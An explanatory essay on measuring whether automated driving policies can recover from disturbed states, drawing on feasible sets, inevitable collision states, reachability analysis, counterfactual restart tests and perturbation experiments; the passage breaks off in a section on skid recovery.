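# Recoverability as a safety measure for driving policies

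## What recoverability asks, and why crash counts do not answer it

Recoverability is a safety measure for automated driving. It measures whether a vehicle that is in trouble, or at least off its normal course, can return to safe driving without hitting anything or leaving the road. The vehicle might be skidding, half out of its lane, or in the path of a van that has run a red light. Engineers apply the idea to the car's physics, its driving software, and the backup systems that can take over from that software, and they can get different answers for the same car at the same moment.

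A driving policy, or controller, is the software that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and speed commands or a short planned path. Today it is often a neural network. The state is everything that determines what can happen next, such as position, speed, heading, tyre grip, the motion of other road users and whatever the policy holds in memory. A policy rarely has access to all of it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such systems act on the history of their observations instead. A child behind a parked lorry is part of the state even if no camera has a view of her.

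Most tests of recovery take place in simulation. A rollout is one simulated run from a given state, with the policy acting at every step. Rollouts are closed loop, meaning each action changes what the policy observes next. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded observations and the tester scores its output, which has no effect on the next observation.

### Thirty metres from an obstacle

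Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a load falls off a truck and comes to rest in the lane 30 m ahead. The road is dry and the car can brake at 8 m/s². Leave swerving aside. A car with speed v, braking deceleration a and a delay t before the brakes act needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. The second term is 400/16 = 25 m whoever is driving, so everything turns on the delay.

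| Who brakes | Delay | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal controller | none | 25 m | stops 5 m short |
| The car's own policy | 1 s | 20 + 25 = 45 m | hits the load at about 15.5 m/s |
| A fallback controller | 0.2 s | 4 + 25 = 29 m | stops 1 m short |

After its one-second delay, the slow policy has 10 m left to brake, so its impact speed is √(400 − 2·8·10) ≈ 15.5 m/s.

Researchers use "recoverability" in three senses. It can mean that some control could save the car, that the policy under test saves it, or that the policy saves it with help, either from a correction to its commands or from a fallback controller that takes over when the policy is in trouble. The car in the example is recoverable in the first and third senses but not the second, so calling it "recoverable" means little unless the sense is specified.

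The answers also change easily. The fallback must act within 0.25 s, because the car covers its 5 m of slack in that time. After that, braking cannot stop the car before the load, and if swerving cannot avoid a collision either, the car is in what the control literature calls an inevitable collision state. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², immediate braking needs 50 m and all three answers become no. The result also depends on the policy's memory. If the load had landed 0.8 s earlier, and the slow policy were already that far through its delay when the car reached the 30 m mark, the car would need 29 m and would stop in time, even though its position and speed at that mark would be the same as before.

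### Safe now and safe later

The car, following its own policy, hits the load about 1.56 s after the load lands. Braking could have prevented the collision only during the first 0.25 s. For the remaining 1.3 s before impact, the car is in its lane and touching nothing, so a check for collisions would pass every frame.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, give definitions that keep the two kinds of safety apart. A safe state is one with no collision or road departure at that moment, whatever follows. The feasible set of a policy π contains the states from which π stays safe indefinitely without help:

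F_π = {s : s_t is safe for every t = 0, 1, 2, …, where s_0 = s and the policy chooses each action, a_t = π(s_t)}

If a vehicle is in a safe state outside this set and nothing intervenes, it will sooner or later become unsafe. That is simply what being outside the set means. The set belongs to the policy as much as to the car. With a load that has just landed and a speed of 20 m/s, the slow policy needs at least 45 m, while an ideal controller needs 25 m. Between those distances the car is unharmed, physically savable and certain to crash under the policy that is driving it. (Guan and Li's recoverable set consists of the states outside the feasible set from which some corrected policy can bring the vehicle safely back in.)

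Their procedure for finding the feasible set works backwards from failure. It starts with all safe states and removes any state from which the policy's next action leads to an unsafe state. Each later round removes any state from which the next action leads to a state already removed. After k rounds, the remaining states are exactly those from which the policy stays safe for k steps, and Guan and Li prove that the process converges on the feasible set. In the braking example, the early rounds remove only the states just before impact, and later rounds remove states farther back on the road.

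Nobody can list every state of real traffic, so Guan and Li train a neural network to estimate whether a state is feasible, using simulated runs of limited length. In one test case, taken from a recorded drive, the tested car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s. A second car moves towards the main road from the side, then stops to let the tested car pass, but the policy keeps slowing for the light. At 9.0 s the feasibility estimate falls below 0.3, their threshold for having left the feasible set, and it stays below. The second car pulls out at 11.3 s. The policy brakes harder, and at 14.1 s the tested car enters an unsafe state.

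The warning came five seconds before the failure. The network's estimate changed at 9.0 s, but the crash did not become certain then. By Guan and Li's deterministic definition, every state in a run that ends in a collision lies outside the feasible set, including the early states that the network scored close to 1. The certainty also depends on the side car repeating its recorded motion, as it did in the simulation, whereas on a real road its driver might have braked.

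### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Any controller has a feasible set, but this matters more for learned policies because of how they learn. Most start from imitation, where training adjusts the network until its outputs match an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. When the network drives, its own small errors take it to states the expert never visited. It has no examples to copy there, so it is likely to make larger errors. This is usually called compounding error.

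*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on a policy's expected number of mistakes. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the expert's states, and a drive lasts T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most about Tε. In the worst case, the policy then errs at every remaining step, up to T of them, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε.

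*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), a study that uses a popular driving simulator, notes that a policy making 20 decisions per second makes 1,200 in a minute. At an error rate of one in 100,000, the policy would make 0.012 mistakes per minute if mistakes stayed isolated, and 14.4 in the worst case.

A further result from Ross and colleagues takes recovery into account. Suppose a policy has error rate ε in the states that it reaches by itself, and one wrong action followed by expert driving adds at most u to the cost of expert driving throughout. The total extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If it cannot, u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again. With u = 20, one second's worth of steps, the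 figure of 14.4 falls to 0.24. But u depends on the expert's ability to repair the situation, so the result is no evidence that the learned policy could do the same.

The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering and braking. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy's error in operation can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for any method that learns only from recordings and yields a smooth, deterministic policy, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. In the paper's construction, the recordings are consistent with two different systems, and the feedback that stabilises one destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave less error than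 any of the learned policies. The construction is a deliberate worst case, and nobody has shown that cars behave like it. The paper also identifies ways to avoid the problem, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and expert data that cover a wide enough spread of states.

Driving data seldom have that spread. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scarcity of recovery behaviour in training data among the main reasons why imitation alone is not enough. Kieto's training set, for example, holds about 3.3 hours of driving, cut into 236,882 short windows. The car is going straight in 89% of them and braking in 2%. Each recording starts at most 25 cm off the lane centre and 3° off its heading, and there is no other traffic. A policy trained on this data has almost no examples to copy when a load lands 30 m ahead.

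### What a crash count leaves out

Kieto's policy nevertheless drove for hours without a collision, alone on the road. An hour at that rate is 72,000 consecutive decisions. Kieto also reports that the car left the lane or the road, steered back and carried on, but does not claim that the policy recovers systematically. A proposed test that would start the car from measured offsets has not been run. The caution is justified, because we would expect zero crashes on an empty road both from a policy that recovers well and from one that rarely needs to recover.

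Crashes accumulate slowly in real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the actual crash rate at one roundabout as 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, or one crash in roughly 8,300 km. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the general problem, which is that safety-critical events are rare and scattered over a space with many variables. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), road tests would need hundreds of millions or even billions of miles to gather enough of these events.

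A crash count also merges two quantities, and driving more miles would not separate them. The crash rate is the rate at which a vehicle enters dangerous states multiplied by the share of those states from which it fails to recover. For example, two policies could each crash ten times in a million kilometres, even though the first enters ten dangerous states and recovers from none, while the second enters 1,000 and recovers from 990. If other drivers then force each policy into 100 more dangerous states and the recovery rates stay the same, the first policy will crash 100 more times and the second will crash once more.

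A crash count discards most of the evidence that would distinguish these policies. University of Michigan Engineering reports that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. A near miss means the vehicle avoided a crash, but it is an imperfect substitute for a recovery because the other driver may have been the one who braked. Near misses also cover only the dangers that happened to arise on the route.

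### Why open-loop scores cannot show recovery

Much of the field compares policies by open-loop scores, which take little compute and are easy to reproduce. These scores cannot measure recovery because the policy's outputs don't affect what it sees next. If the slow policy from the braking example is tested on a recording in which an expert braked in time, its output is wrong for one second. But the following frames show the expert's car already slowing with room to spare, so the policy never has to deal with the results of its own delay. Yang and colleagues also conclude that open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

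The evidence is mixed on how well such scores predict closed-loop driving in general. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from two benchmarks. Across seven methods, the distance between the planned and the recorded path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43). The NAVSIM benchmark checks a single four-second plan for collisions, road departures and progress. Its aggregate score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight methods. Even so, the method that scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road came fifth of the eight in closed loop, where slow driving lowers the score. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model to closed-loop driving, describes near-human open-loop scores as only a weak reflection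 of closed-loop ability.

The comparison covers only eight methods, so the correlation may well shift as more results come in. Even a perfect correlation would not help much with assessing recovery, because the closed-loop score in that comparison combines route completion with infraction penalties. It does not measure how often a policy got into trouble or how often it recovered. To measure that, a tester has to deliberately put the vehicle into a disturbed state and let the policy drive on from there, as restart tests do.

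## Whether any control could save the vehicle

Some restart tests are impossible to pass. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. Every policy fails from that state, so the failure is not evidence against any of them. If a tester includes many such states, a good policy gets a poor score for failures it could not have avoided.

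In the physical view, a state is recoverable if some control would keep the vehicle safe from then on, whether or not any existing policy would find it. Recoverability then depends on the state, the vehicle's dynamics and what other road users do, but not on which policy is driving. This definition separates crashes that a better driver would have avoided from those that nobody could have avoided.

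A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires automated vehicles to have an accident-prevention system and sets rules for cases where some harm is unavoidable. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) argue in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that nobody can apply those rules without a formal test of whether a crash is avoidable. A car that wrongly treats a crash as unavoidable gives up a manoeuvre that would have worked, while one that detects an unavoidable crash too late loses time to prepare for the impact.

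### Inevitable collision states

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, introduced the name for states that are beyond saving. An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the vehicle follows. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the formal version:

s is an inevitable collision state if, for every φ in Φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision state

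Here Φ contains every sequence of commands that the vehicle can physically carry out, and φ(s, t) is the state that the sequence φ leads to after time t. Different sequences may lead to different collisions. For example, a car may be bound to hit either a lorry or a barrier, at different times, depending on which way it steers.

Fraichard derives three requirements for a planner to avoid states from which no control can prevent a collision. It must account for the vehicle's own dynamics, which set the braking distance v²/(2a). It must also account for the future motion of other objects. For a robot on a straight track with an object approaching at speed w, the distance rises to (v + w)²/(2a), since the robot must stop, then reverse until it matches the object's speed. With v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², an object approaching at 5 m/s raises the distance from 25 m to 39 m. Finally, the planner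 must look ahead without a time limit, because the collision can be arbitrarily far in the future.

Fraichard then examined the collision avoidance of robots that had guided museum visitors for long periods with no noticeable collision problems. Every robot broke at least one requirement. He conjectured that they had avoided collisions only because the visitors got out of the way. Crash counts for cars have the same weakness, since other people's evasive action also lowers the count.

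The states that remain once we remove all collisions and all inevitable collision states form the viability kernel:

K = {s : some φ in Φ keeps φ(s, t) safe for every t ≥ 0}

As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes, the collision-free states outside K are exactly the inevitable collision states. Every policy's feasible set lies inside K, because if a policy stays safe forever from a state, then some control can. If a state is in K but outside a policy's feasible set, the policy fails even though another control would keep the vehicle safe, as happened between 25 m and 45 m from the fallen load.

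From a state in K, the vehicle can stay safe but may not be able to return to normal driving. LaValle describes a car that cannot back out of a dead-end alley. It can stop and stay there, so it is not in an inevitable collision state, but few people would say it had recovered. If recovery must include a return, one can instead compute a reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which some control brings the vehicle to a chosen target without a violation on the way.

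### Working backwards from the collision

Nobody can try every control sequence, since there are infinitely many. Backward reachability gets round this by starting from the collisions. It resembles Guan and Li's procedure for the feasible set, except that it uses the best available action at each step where they use the policy's action. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain the method in continuous time. In short time steps it goes as follows:

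1. Define a function g(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in collision states. The usual choice is the distance to the nearest collision state, with a minus sign inside the collision set.
2. Lay a grid over the state space and set V₀(x) = g(x) at every point.
3. At each point, consider every control a and every disturbance b for one time step, and let x′ be the state that results. Update the value to V_{k+1}(x) = min{g(x), max_a min_b V_k(x′)}.
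4. Repeat until the steps cover the chosen horizon, or until the values stop changing.

The value at a point is the smallest clearance the vehicle will have under the best control and the worst disturbances. Points with a value of zero or less make up the backward reachable tube, from which the vehicle cannot be guaranteed to avoid a collision within the horizon. At all other points, the control that achieves the maximum keeps the vehicle safe.

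For a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and able to brake at 8 m/s², the tube extends 16 m back from the obstacle with a one-second horizon, 24 m with two seconds and 25 m with 2.5 seconds. Longer horizons don't extend it further, because the braking car has stopped by then. This is why Fraichard accepts a horizon equal to the car's stopping time when nothing else is moving.

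The method models other road users as the disturbance b, treating them as opponents who can respond instantly to whatever the vehicle does. This gives a strong guarantee but works poorly for ordinary traffic. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver could swerve across the line at any moment, so a worst-case calculation would put much of normal driving inside the tube. A method could instead assume a particular future for the other vehicles, but then the label's accuracy would depend on that prediction. *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* takes a middle course by including uncertainty about other objects' trajectories in the definition of an inevitable collision state.

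The size of the computation is a harder obstacle. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and ten billion for five. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) says problems become intractable at about five variables. Two cars, each with two coordinates, a heading and a speed, need eight. Storing one four-byte number for each of the resulting 10¹⁶ points would take 40 petabytes.

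Bansal and colleagues describe a method that reduces the computation by splitting some systems into smaller parts, and it gives exact results for a ten-variable model of a drone. But according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the classical method is still limited to systems with few variables because its computation grows exponentially. Even when the computation is feasible, a viability kernel from a finite grid may include unsafe states, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns.

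### Rerunning the last two seconds

Waiting for a simulated crash, rewinding, and trying something else takes much less computation. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) did this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* for a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. The tested car drove straight through a junction without traffic lights. One car was ahead of it, and another either turned across its path or came from the side. Policies trained by reinforcement learning drove the other cars.

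After each collision, Nishiyama and colleagues restarted the simulation 2.0 s before the impact, a figure based on research into human reaction times. The other cars' policies ran again as well, so those cars could react. (In log replay they would have repeated their recorded motion.) The researchers then tried two kinds of change:

- **New settings for the same planner.** An optimiser had 100 attempts to find better values for three parameters, one governing deceleration and two governing how wide an area the planner watches for other cars. If any setting avoided the crash, the failure was "planner-specific avoidable".
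- **A different policy.** If no setting worked, a collision-avoiding policy took over. At every step it sampled 30 actions and chose the one with the lowest estimated chance of a crash, where the estimate assumed random driving afterwards. A crash that only this policy avoided was a "generic avoidable" failure.

They ran each scene 15,000 times with other cars that all drove in a similar way, and 15,000 times with more diverse ones.

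| Scene | Other cars | Collisions | New settings avoided | Only the different policy avoided | Neither avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning car | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Turning car | diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing car | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing car | diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The two changes together avoided 377 of the 511 collisions. In one planner-specific case, the car ahead stopped abruptly in a bend. The tested car braked, but because its area of attention was too narrow, it accelerated again and hit the stopped car. A wider area should have prevented that crash, though Nishiyama and colleagues caution that it could affect the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

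They call the remaining 134 collisions unavoidable, but the experiment shows only that two searches failed to avoid them. Some do look unavoidable, such as a group in which the other car had left its course and driven straight at the tested car. Collisions with stationary obstacles should always have been avoidable, because the tested car never exceeded 2 m/s and, braking at 1 m/s², could always stop within the two seconds. Because the speeds were so low, the study is better evidence for the method than for how often crashes on real roads are avoidable.

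### Recoverable actions in XMind

Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *XMind*, apply the same idea to individual actions. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, drives a car on a simulated motorway. At each step it chooses to change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Guo and colleagues leave the model unchanged but give it a memory of dangerous moments that records which actions would have left the car able to recover.

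Each record is built by returning to a saved state and testing every available action. The car takes the action for one decision interval, and then a continuation policy drives for the rest of a 4 s rollout. The two continuation policies are the Intelligent Driver Model and a policy that always takes the action that minimises risk at that moment. Each runs in the original traffic and in three versions that rescale the motion of the surrounding vehicles, making eight rollouts per action.

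Under traffic condition ξₙ, an action a is recoverable if at least one of the two policies avoids a collision. In that case Rec(a, ξₙ) = 1, and otherwise it is 0. The score q is the share of conditions with no way out:

q(a) = 1 − ¼ · [Rec(a, ξ₁) + Rec(a, ξ₂) + Rec(a, ξ₃) + Rec(a, ξ₄)]

Actions with q = 0 are recoverable, and those with q ≥ 0.5 are dangerous. Actions with values in between are uncertain. With four conditions, the only such value is q = 0.25.

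After a crash, Guo and colleagues search backward through the saved decision steps until they find one with a recoverable action. They treat this step as the last point where the car could have avoided the collision. They store it only if another action there was dangerous, because otherwise the choice at that step was not decisive. In one stored case, moving right was recoverable under all four conditions, while each of the other four actions ended in a collision in every rollout. When a similar danger comes up later and the model's first choice differs from the stored advice, the model receives the record and chooses again.

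The agent finished between 83.3% and 93.3% of its runs without a collision, depending on the traffic, and beat the next-best method by nearly seven percentage points in each setting. To isolate the effect of the recoverability check, Guo and colleagues removed it and let the language model write the advice by reflecting on what had happened. In the densest traffic, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 78.9%. With 90 runs per variant, that is a fall from 75 successes to 71, which could easily be chance. Giving a memoryless model a few frames of recent traffic raised its success rate much more, from 50.0% to 66.7%. The ablation also tests only whether checked advice is more useful than unchecked advice, not whether the labels are right.

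These scores may be too generous. Guo and colleagues point out that the policy that succeeds may differ from one traffic condition to the next. Suppose the car-following policy avoids a collision in only two of four conditions, and the risk-minimising policy only in the other two. The action scores q = 0, yet a car that had to choose one of these policies beforehand would crash in half the conditions. Backward reachability has the opposite bias because it lets the disturbance respond to the control.

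### Small libraries and short horizons

Both studies count a crash as unavoidable, or an action as dangerous, when a handful of alternatives fail, even though a richer set of manoeuvres might have succeeded. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If an obstacle is 20 m ahead and the library contains only braking, the crash counts as unavoidable. But if the road alongside is free and the car has to move 2 m sideways to get past, a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s² moves it that far in √(2·2/7) ≈ 0.76 s. The car travels about 15 m in that time, so it has moved far enough sideways about 5 m before reaching the obstacle.

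The distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. With these figures the two are equal at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). A braking-only library loses little below that speed, but as speed rises further it counts as unrecoverable more and more states that a swerve could save. For the load that lands 30 m ahead, adding a swerve moves the last moment for a rescue from 0.25 s after the load lands to about 0.74 s.

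In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) label a state safe if at least one emergency manoeuvre from a fixed library keeps the vehicle clear of obstacles for a set time. Adding manoeuvres can only move states from unsafe to safe, so the only error a small library can cause is labelling recoverable states unsafe.

A short horizon makes the opposite error, passing states that lead to a collision after the rollout ends. With a limit of one second, the braking car at 20 m/s would pass from any distance over 16 m, although it needs 25 m to stop. The 4 s limit in XMind is long enough for that car to stop on a dry road, but not on a slippery one that allows braking at only 4 m/s². If the car starts braking 49 m from the obstacle on the slippery road, the rollout ends with it 1 m away and still moving at 4 m/s. The rollout counts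 as a success, although the car would hit the obstacle 0.3 s later.

Swerves can hide the same problem. A car that starts its swerve at the last possible moment, 15 m out, is still moving sideways at 5.3 m/s as it passes the obstacle, and it needs another 2 m of road to straighten up. If the rollout ends at the obstacle, the test misses a crash into a barrier 3 m to the side. The necessary horizon also depends on speed. Vamsi and colleagues tested their method on a small simulated racing car at 4 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², a car at that speed stops in half a second, while one at 20 m/s takes two and a half seconds.

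A defender of the physical view can reply that a tester only has to name the library of manoeuvres and the time horizon. I think this reply mostly works, but it makes the claim more modest. "Recoverable" then means that at least one manoeuvre in the library avoided a collision over that horizon, in this simulator, under these assumptions about other traffic. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same label, whichever policy is under test, so testers can use it to remove the same hopeless start states for every policy they compare.

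A positive label, which means that some manoeuvre saved the vehicle, is more trustworthy than a negative one because a sceptic can inspect the manoeuvre and run it for longer. A negative label means only that no manoeuvre in the library worked. If the library contains only braking, the tester will blame bad luck for a crash that a competent swerve would have prevented.

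## Whether the policy itself recovers

A manoeuvre that would keep the car safe is no help if the policy never makes it. Guan and Li show this in a small simulation of a car on a motorway with a slip road and a construction zone. The car's speed is fixed, and its policy controls only its sideways motion. Near the centre of the lane, the policy steers back towards the centre. Everywhere else it steers away, and the car eventually reaches an unsafe state, although another policy could keep it safe from some of those positions.

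On the second view, a tester starts the policy from a disturbed state and checks whether it gets the car back to safe driving without a violation on the way. This needs no library of manoeuvres, because the policy produces its own. The test shows what would happen to the people in the car, including the effects of weaknesses that a calculation from the car's physics leaves out, such as the one-second delay that made the slow policy hit the fallen load.

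A failed attempt doesn't show whether the policy drove badly or recovery from the start state was impossible. A recovery rate of 40% might therefore be poor or close to the best possible, and the rates are more informative when several policies are tested from the same start states.

### Early perturbation tests

Early tests of this kind involved policies trained by imitation, whose training data seldom include examples of getting back on course. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes ways to add them. One is to record from three cameras, two of them shifted to the left and right, and adjust the steering recorded for the shifted views as if the car had drifted there. Another is to add slowly varying noise to the steering during a demonstration, so the car drifts and the expert has to correct it.

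*ChauffeurNet* (2018) tested whether training of this sort works. Its data came from about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The researchers made extra examples by taking a recorded path, moving its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turning the car there by up to 60°, and fitting a smooth path back to the original end point. They then started several versions of the policy on the approach to a bend, with 20 combinations of speed, offset from the lane centre and heading error.

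The version trained by plain imitation recovered from none of the 20 disturbed starts. A version also trained on the disturbed examples recovered from the slower half. The two versions that recovered from all 20 also had training penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and put less weight on copying the expert. Every version, including the one that never recovered, had done well at following lanes on straight and curved roads and at stopping for signs and red lights, so these ordinary driving tests did not show the differences that the disturbed starts revealed.

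Later studies found a similar gap. *VISTA 2.0* (2021) used a simulator built from recorded drives to compare plain imitation with guided policy learning, in which a controller with access to the simulator's internal state demonstrates the right steering from off-centre positions. The test began with the car turned by 30° and 2 m from the lane centre. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues started policies with small offsets in 24 simulated scenarios and checked whether the car settled where a human driver would position it in the lane. One policy had learned only from recordings, while two others had trained in simulators, where they experienced the consequences of their own errors.

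| Test | Plain imitation | Trained on off-course states |
|---|---|---|
| *ChauffeurNet*, 20 starts before a bend | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 (best two versions) |
| *VISTA 2.0*, ordinary camera | 27% | 90% |
| *VISTA 2.0*, lidar | 16% | 83% |
| *VISTA 2.0*, event camera | 0% | 90% |
| Goff and colleagues, 24 lane scenarios | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 (both policies) |

An event camera records changes in brightness instead of whole images. The imitation policy that used one never recovered, although its open-loop error by day was less than a hundredth of its rival's. Plain imitation had the lower open-loop error in 17 of the 18 comparisons in *VISTA 2.0*, and also in the other two studies. *ChauffeurNet* also scored open-loop predictions on disturbed examples, and there the plain version did worse than the one trained with disturbances, as it should have. So the ordinary open-loop scores were misleading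 partly because the test data contained so few disturbed states. An open-loop test on disturbed states can at least show whether a policy plans a way back, though not whether the car would get there.

The successful policies had trained on situations like those in the tests. *ChauffeurNet* trained and tested its policy on offsets and heading errors, and the guided policies in *VISTA 2.0* learned from random off-centre starts. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn to return to its lane if its training includes examples of doing so, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can recover from kinds of trouble that its training left out.

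### Recoveries that depend on the map

A policy may also return to its lane because it is given information about where the lane is. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigates why several imitation policies did so well in the CARLA driving simulator. The policies had learned from fixed recordings, without the shifted views that usually teach recovery. Compounding errors should have carried them off their roughly 1.5 km routes, but mostly did not.

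The explanation lay in the route description. Each policy received a series of target points from a map, placed about 30 m apart in the centre of the lane. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of a policy with these points and another with simple commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed more than 30 m from the lane or took a wrong turn. The version with commands completed 56% and went astray 0.86 times per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated views to its training improved neither figure.

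They then forced the car out of its lane in two models that used target points. In both, the planned path turned towards the nearest point. This works when the point is close, because the car drives back to the lane centre and into familiar states. When the point lies beyond a bend, steering towards it can take the car across the corner and into the opposing lane.

Such recoveries are real as long as the map is right and the car's estimated position on it is accurate. But they depend on both the policy and the map, so a tester who leaves the target points in place cannot tell how much the policy contributes. The distance to the next target point also becomes part of the start state, since a car 3 m out of its lane may recover with a point 5 m ahead and fail with one 40 m ahead.

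### The CARLA offset protocol

Kieto, whose policy drove for hours on empty simulated roads, proposes a systematic version of the perturbation test. The tester picks a point on the lane centre and places the car at a lateral offset Δy and a heading offset Δψ from it:

- Δy is ±1, ±2 or ±3 m
- Δψ is 0°, ±15° or ±30°

This gives 30 start states for each point on the road. The largest offsets are 12 times the lateral displacement and 10 times the heading error at the start of the training recordings. The policy recovers if, within 5 s and without a collision, the car comes within 0.5 m of the lane centre and 5° of the lane's direction and stays within both limits for 1 s. Plotting recovery rate and recovery time against offset size would show at which offsets the policy starts failing to recover, which is more informative than one overall score.

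Kieto has not yet run the test. Kieto saw the recoveries reported so far while watching the policy drive, but did not measure how often the car went off course, how far it went, or how often it failed to come back.

Those observations are still interesting, because the training set contained no recovery demonstrations. The project recorded 4,350 short windows of recovery driving, but only a week after saving the released policy. Kieto hypothesizes that the policy learned from the small corrections at the start of each recording and extended them to larger deviations. The findings of Jaeger and colleagues suggest another explanation. Kieto's policy receives 25 points along the lane centre, spaced 2 m apart and computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. Route markers were also visible in the camera images during training. With a point always close by, the policy may need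 to do little more than steer towards it. Kieto acknowledges the privileged information and proposes removing it in further experiments. Another proposal is to run the offset test on policies trained without the small initial disturbances, with them, and with full recovery drives.

The protocol specifies position and heading but not speed, so anyone who runs it must choose a starting speed. Recovery is much easier from rest than at the training drives' target speed of 18 mph, or about 8 m/s. Suppose a car at that speed starts 3 m from the lane centre, pointing 30° outwards, and can turn with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². Its turning radius is v²/a = 16 m, so it moves another 16·(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 2 m outwards before it is parallel to the lane. It is then 5 m from the lane centre, which on a narrow street could put it on the pavement.

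The second is memory, because the policy bases each decision on its last five observations, which cover a quarter of a second. After a reset, the software fills this history with copies of the first observation, so the policy briefly receives images of a motionless world while the car is moving. Starting the test a little earlier and having another controller steer the car into the disturbed state would avoid this.

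### Recovering from a skid

Position and heading are enough to describe a car that has strayed from its lane, but not one that is sliding. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) tested policies on cars that had already lost control, first in simulation and then on a one-tenth-scale physical car.

A tyre's sideways force grows with its slip angle, the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it moves. The force peaks near the limit of grip and falls as the tyre begins to slide. Electronic stability control, which is standard in production cars, brakes individual wheels to keep the car short of that limit. It prevents skids well but is not designed to end them. Rally drivers can control a sliding car with steering and throttle together, and Ilie and colleagues wanted a policy that could do the same.

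Two quantities can describe a skid. Sideslip, β, is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The yaw rate, r, is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. Plotting one against the other gives a phase plane, in which each point is a state of the skid and an arrow shows where the car's own dynamics would take it next. The origin, with no sideslip and no rotation, is straight driving and a stable equilibrium. The plane also has drift equilibria, where a skilled driver can hold a steady slide, but these are unstable and need constant correction. From many other points the arrows lead away from every equilibrium, so the car will not settle unless something steers it back.

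The signs of β and r matter as much as their sizes. If the signs match, the rotation is turning the car back towards its direction of travel and the slide is shrinking, but if they differ, the rotation is making the slide worse. Two cars can therefore have 25° of sideslip and the same rate of spin while one is recovering and the other is sliding further.

Ilie and colleagues define the recovered region as a small box around straight driving, with seven limits that the car must meet at the same moment:

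| Quantity | Limit (either direction) |
|---|---|
| Steering angle | 10° |
| Sideslip | 4° |
| Yaw rate | 10°/s |
| Rate of change of sideslip | 7 rad/s, about 400°/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 17.5 rad/s², about 1,000°/s² |
| Heading error relative to the path | 5° |
| Distance from the path | 1.1 m |

An attempt succeeds as soon as the car enters this region. The car doesn't have to stay there for a set time, such as Kieto's one second. The limits on the two rates of change are meant to exclude a car that is only passing through, but they are loose. A car whose sideslip is changing at the maximum permitted rate would cross half the permitted sideslip range in one 0.01 s time step.

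The limit on distance from the path applies throughout the attempt as well as at the end. The lane is 2.2 m wide, the car starts at its centre, and the attempt fails as soon as the car is more than 1.1 m from the path. A policy that stops the skid after the car has slid 1.2 m sideways gets no credit, which makes sense if the next lane may be occupied.

### Five controllers and 294 start states

The simulated test covers every combination of four quantities:

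- seven values of sideslip, from −80° to 80°
- seven yaw rates, from −745°/s to 745°/s
- two speeds, 4 and 5 m/s
- three heading errors, −9.7°, 0° and 9.7°

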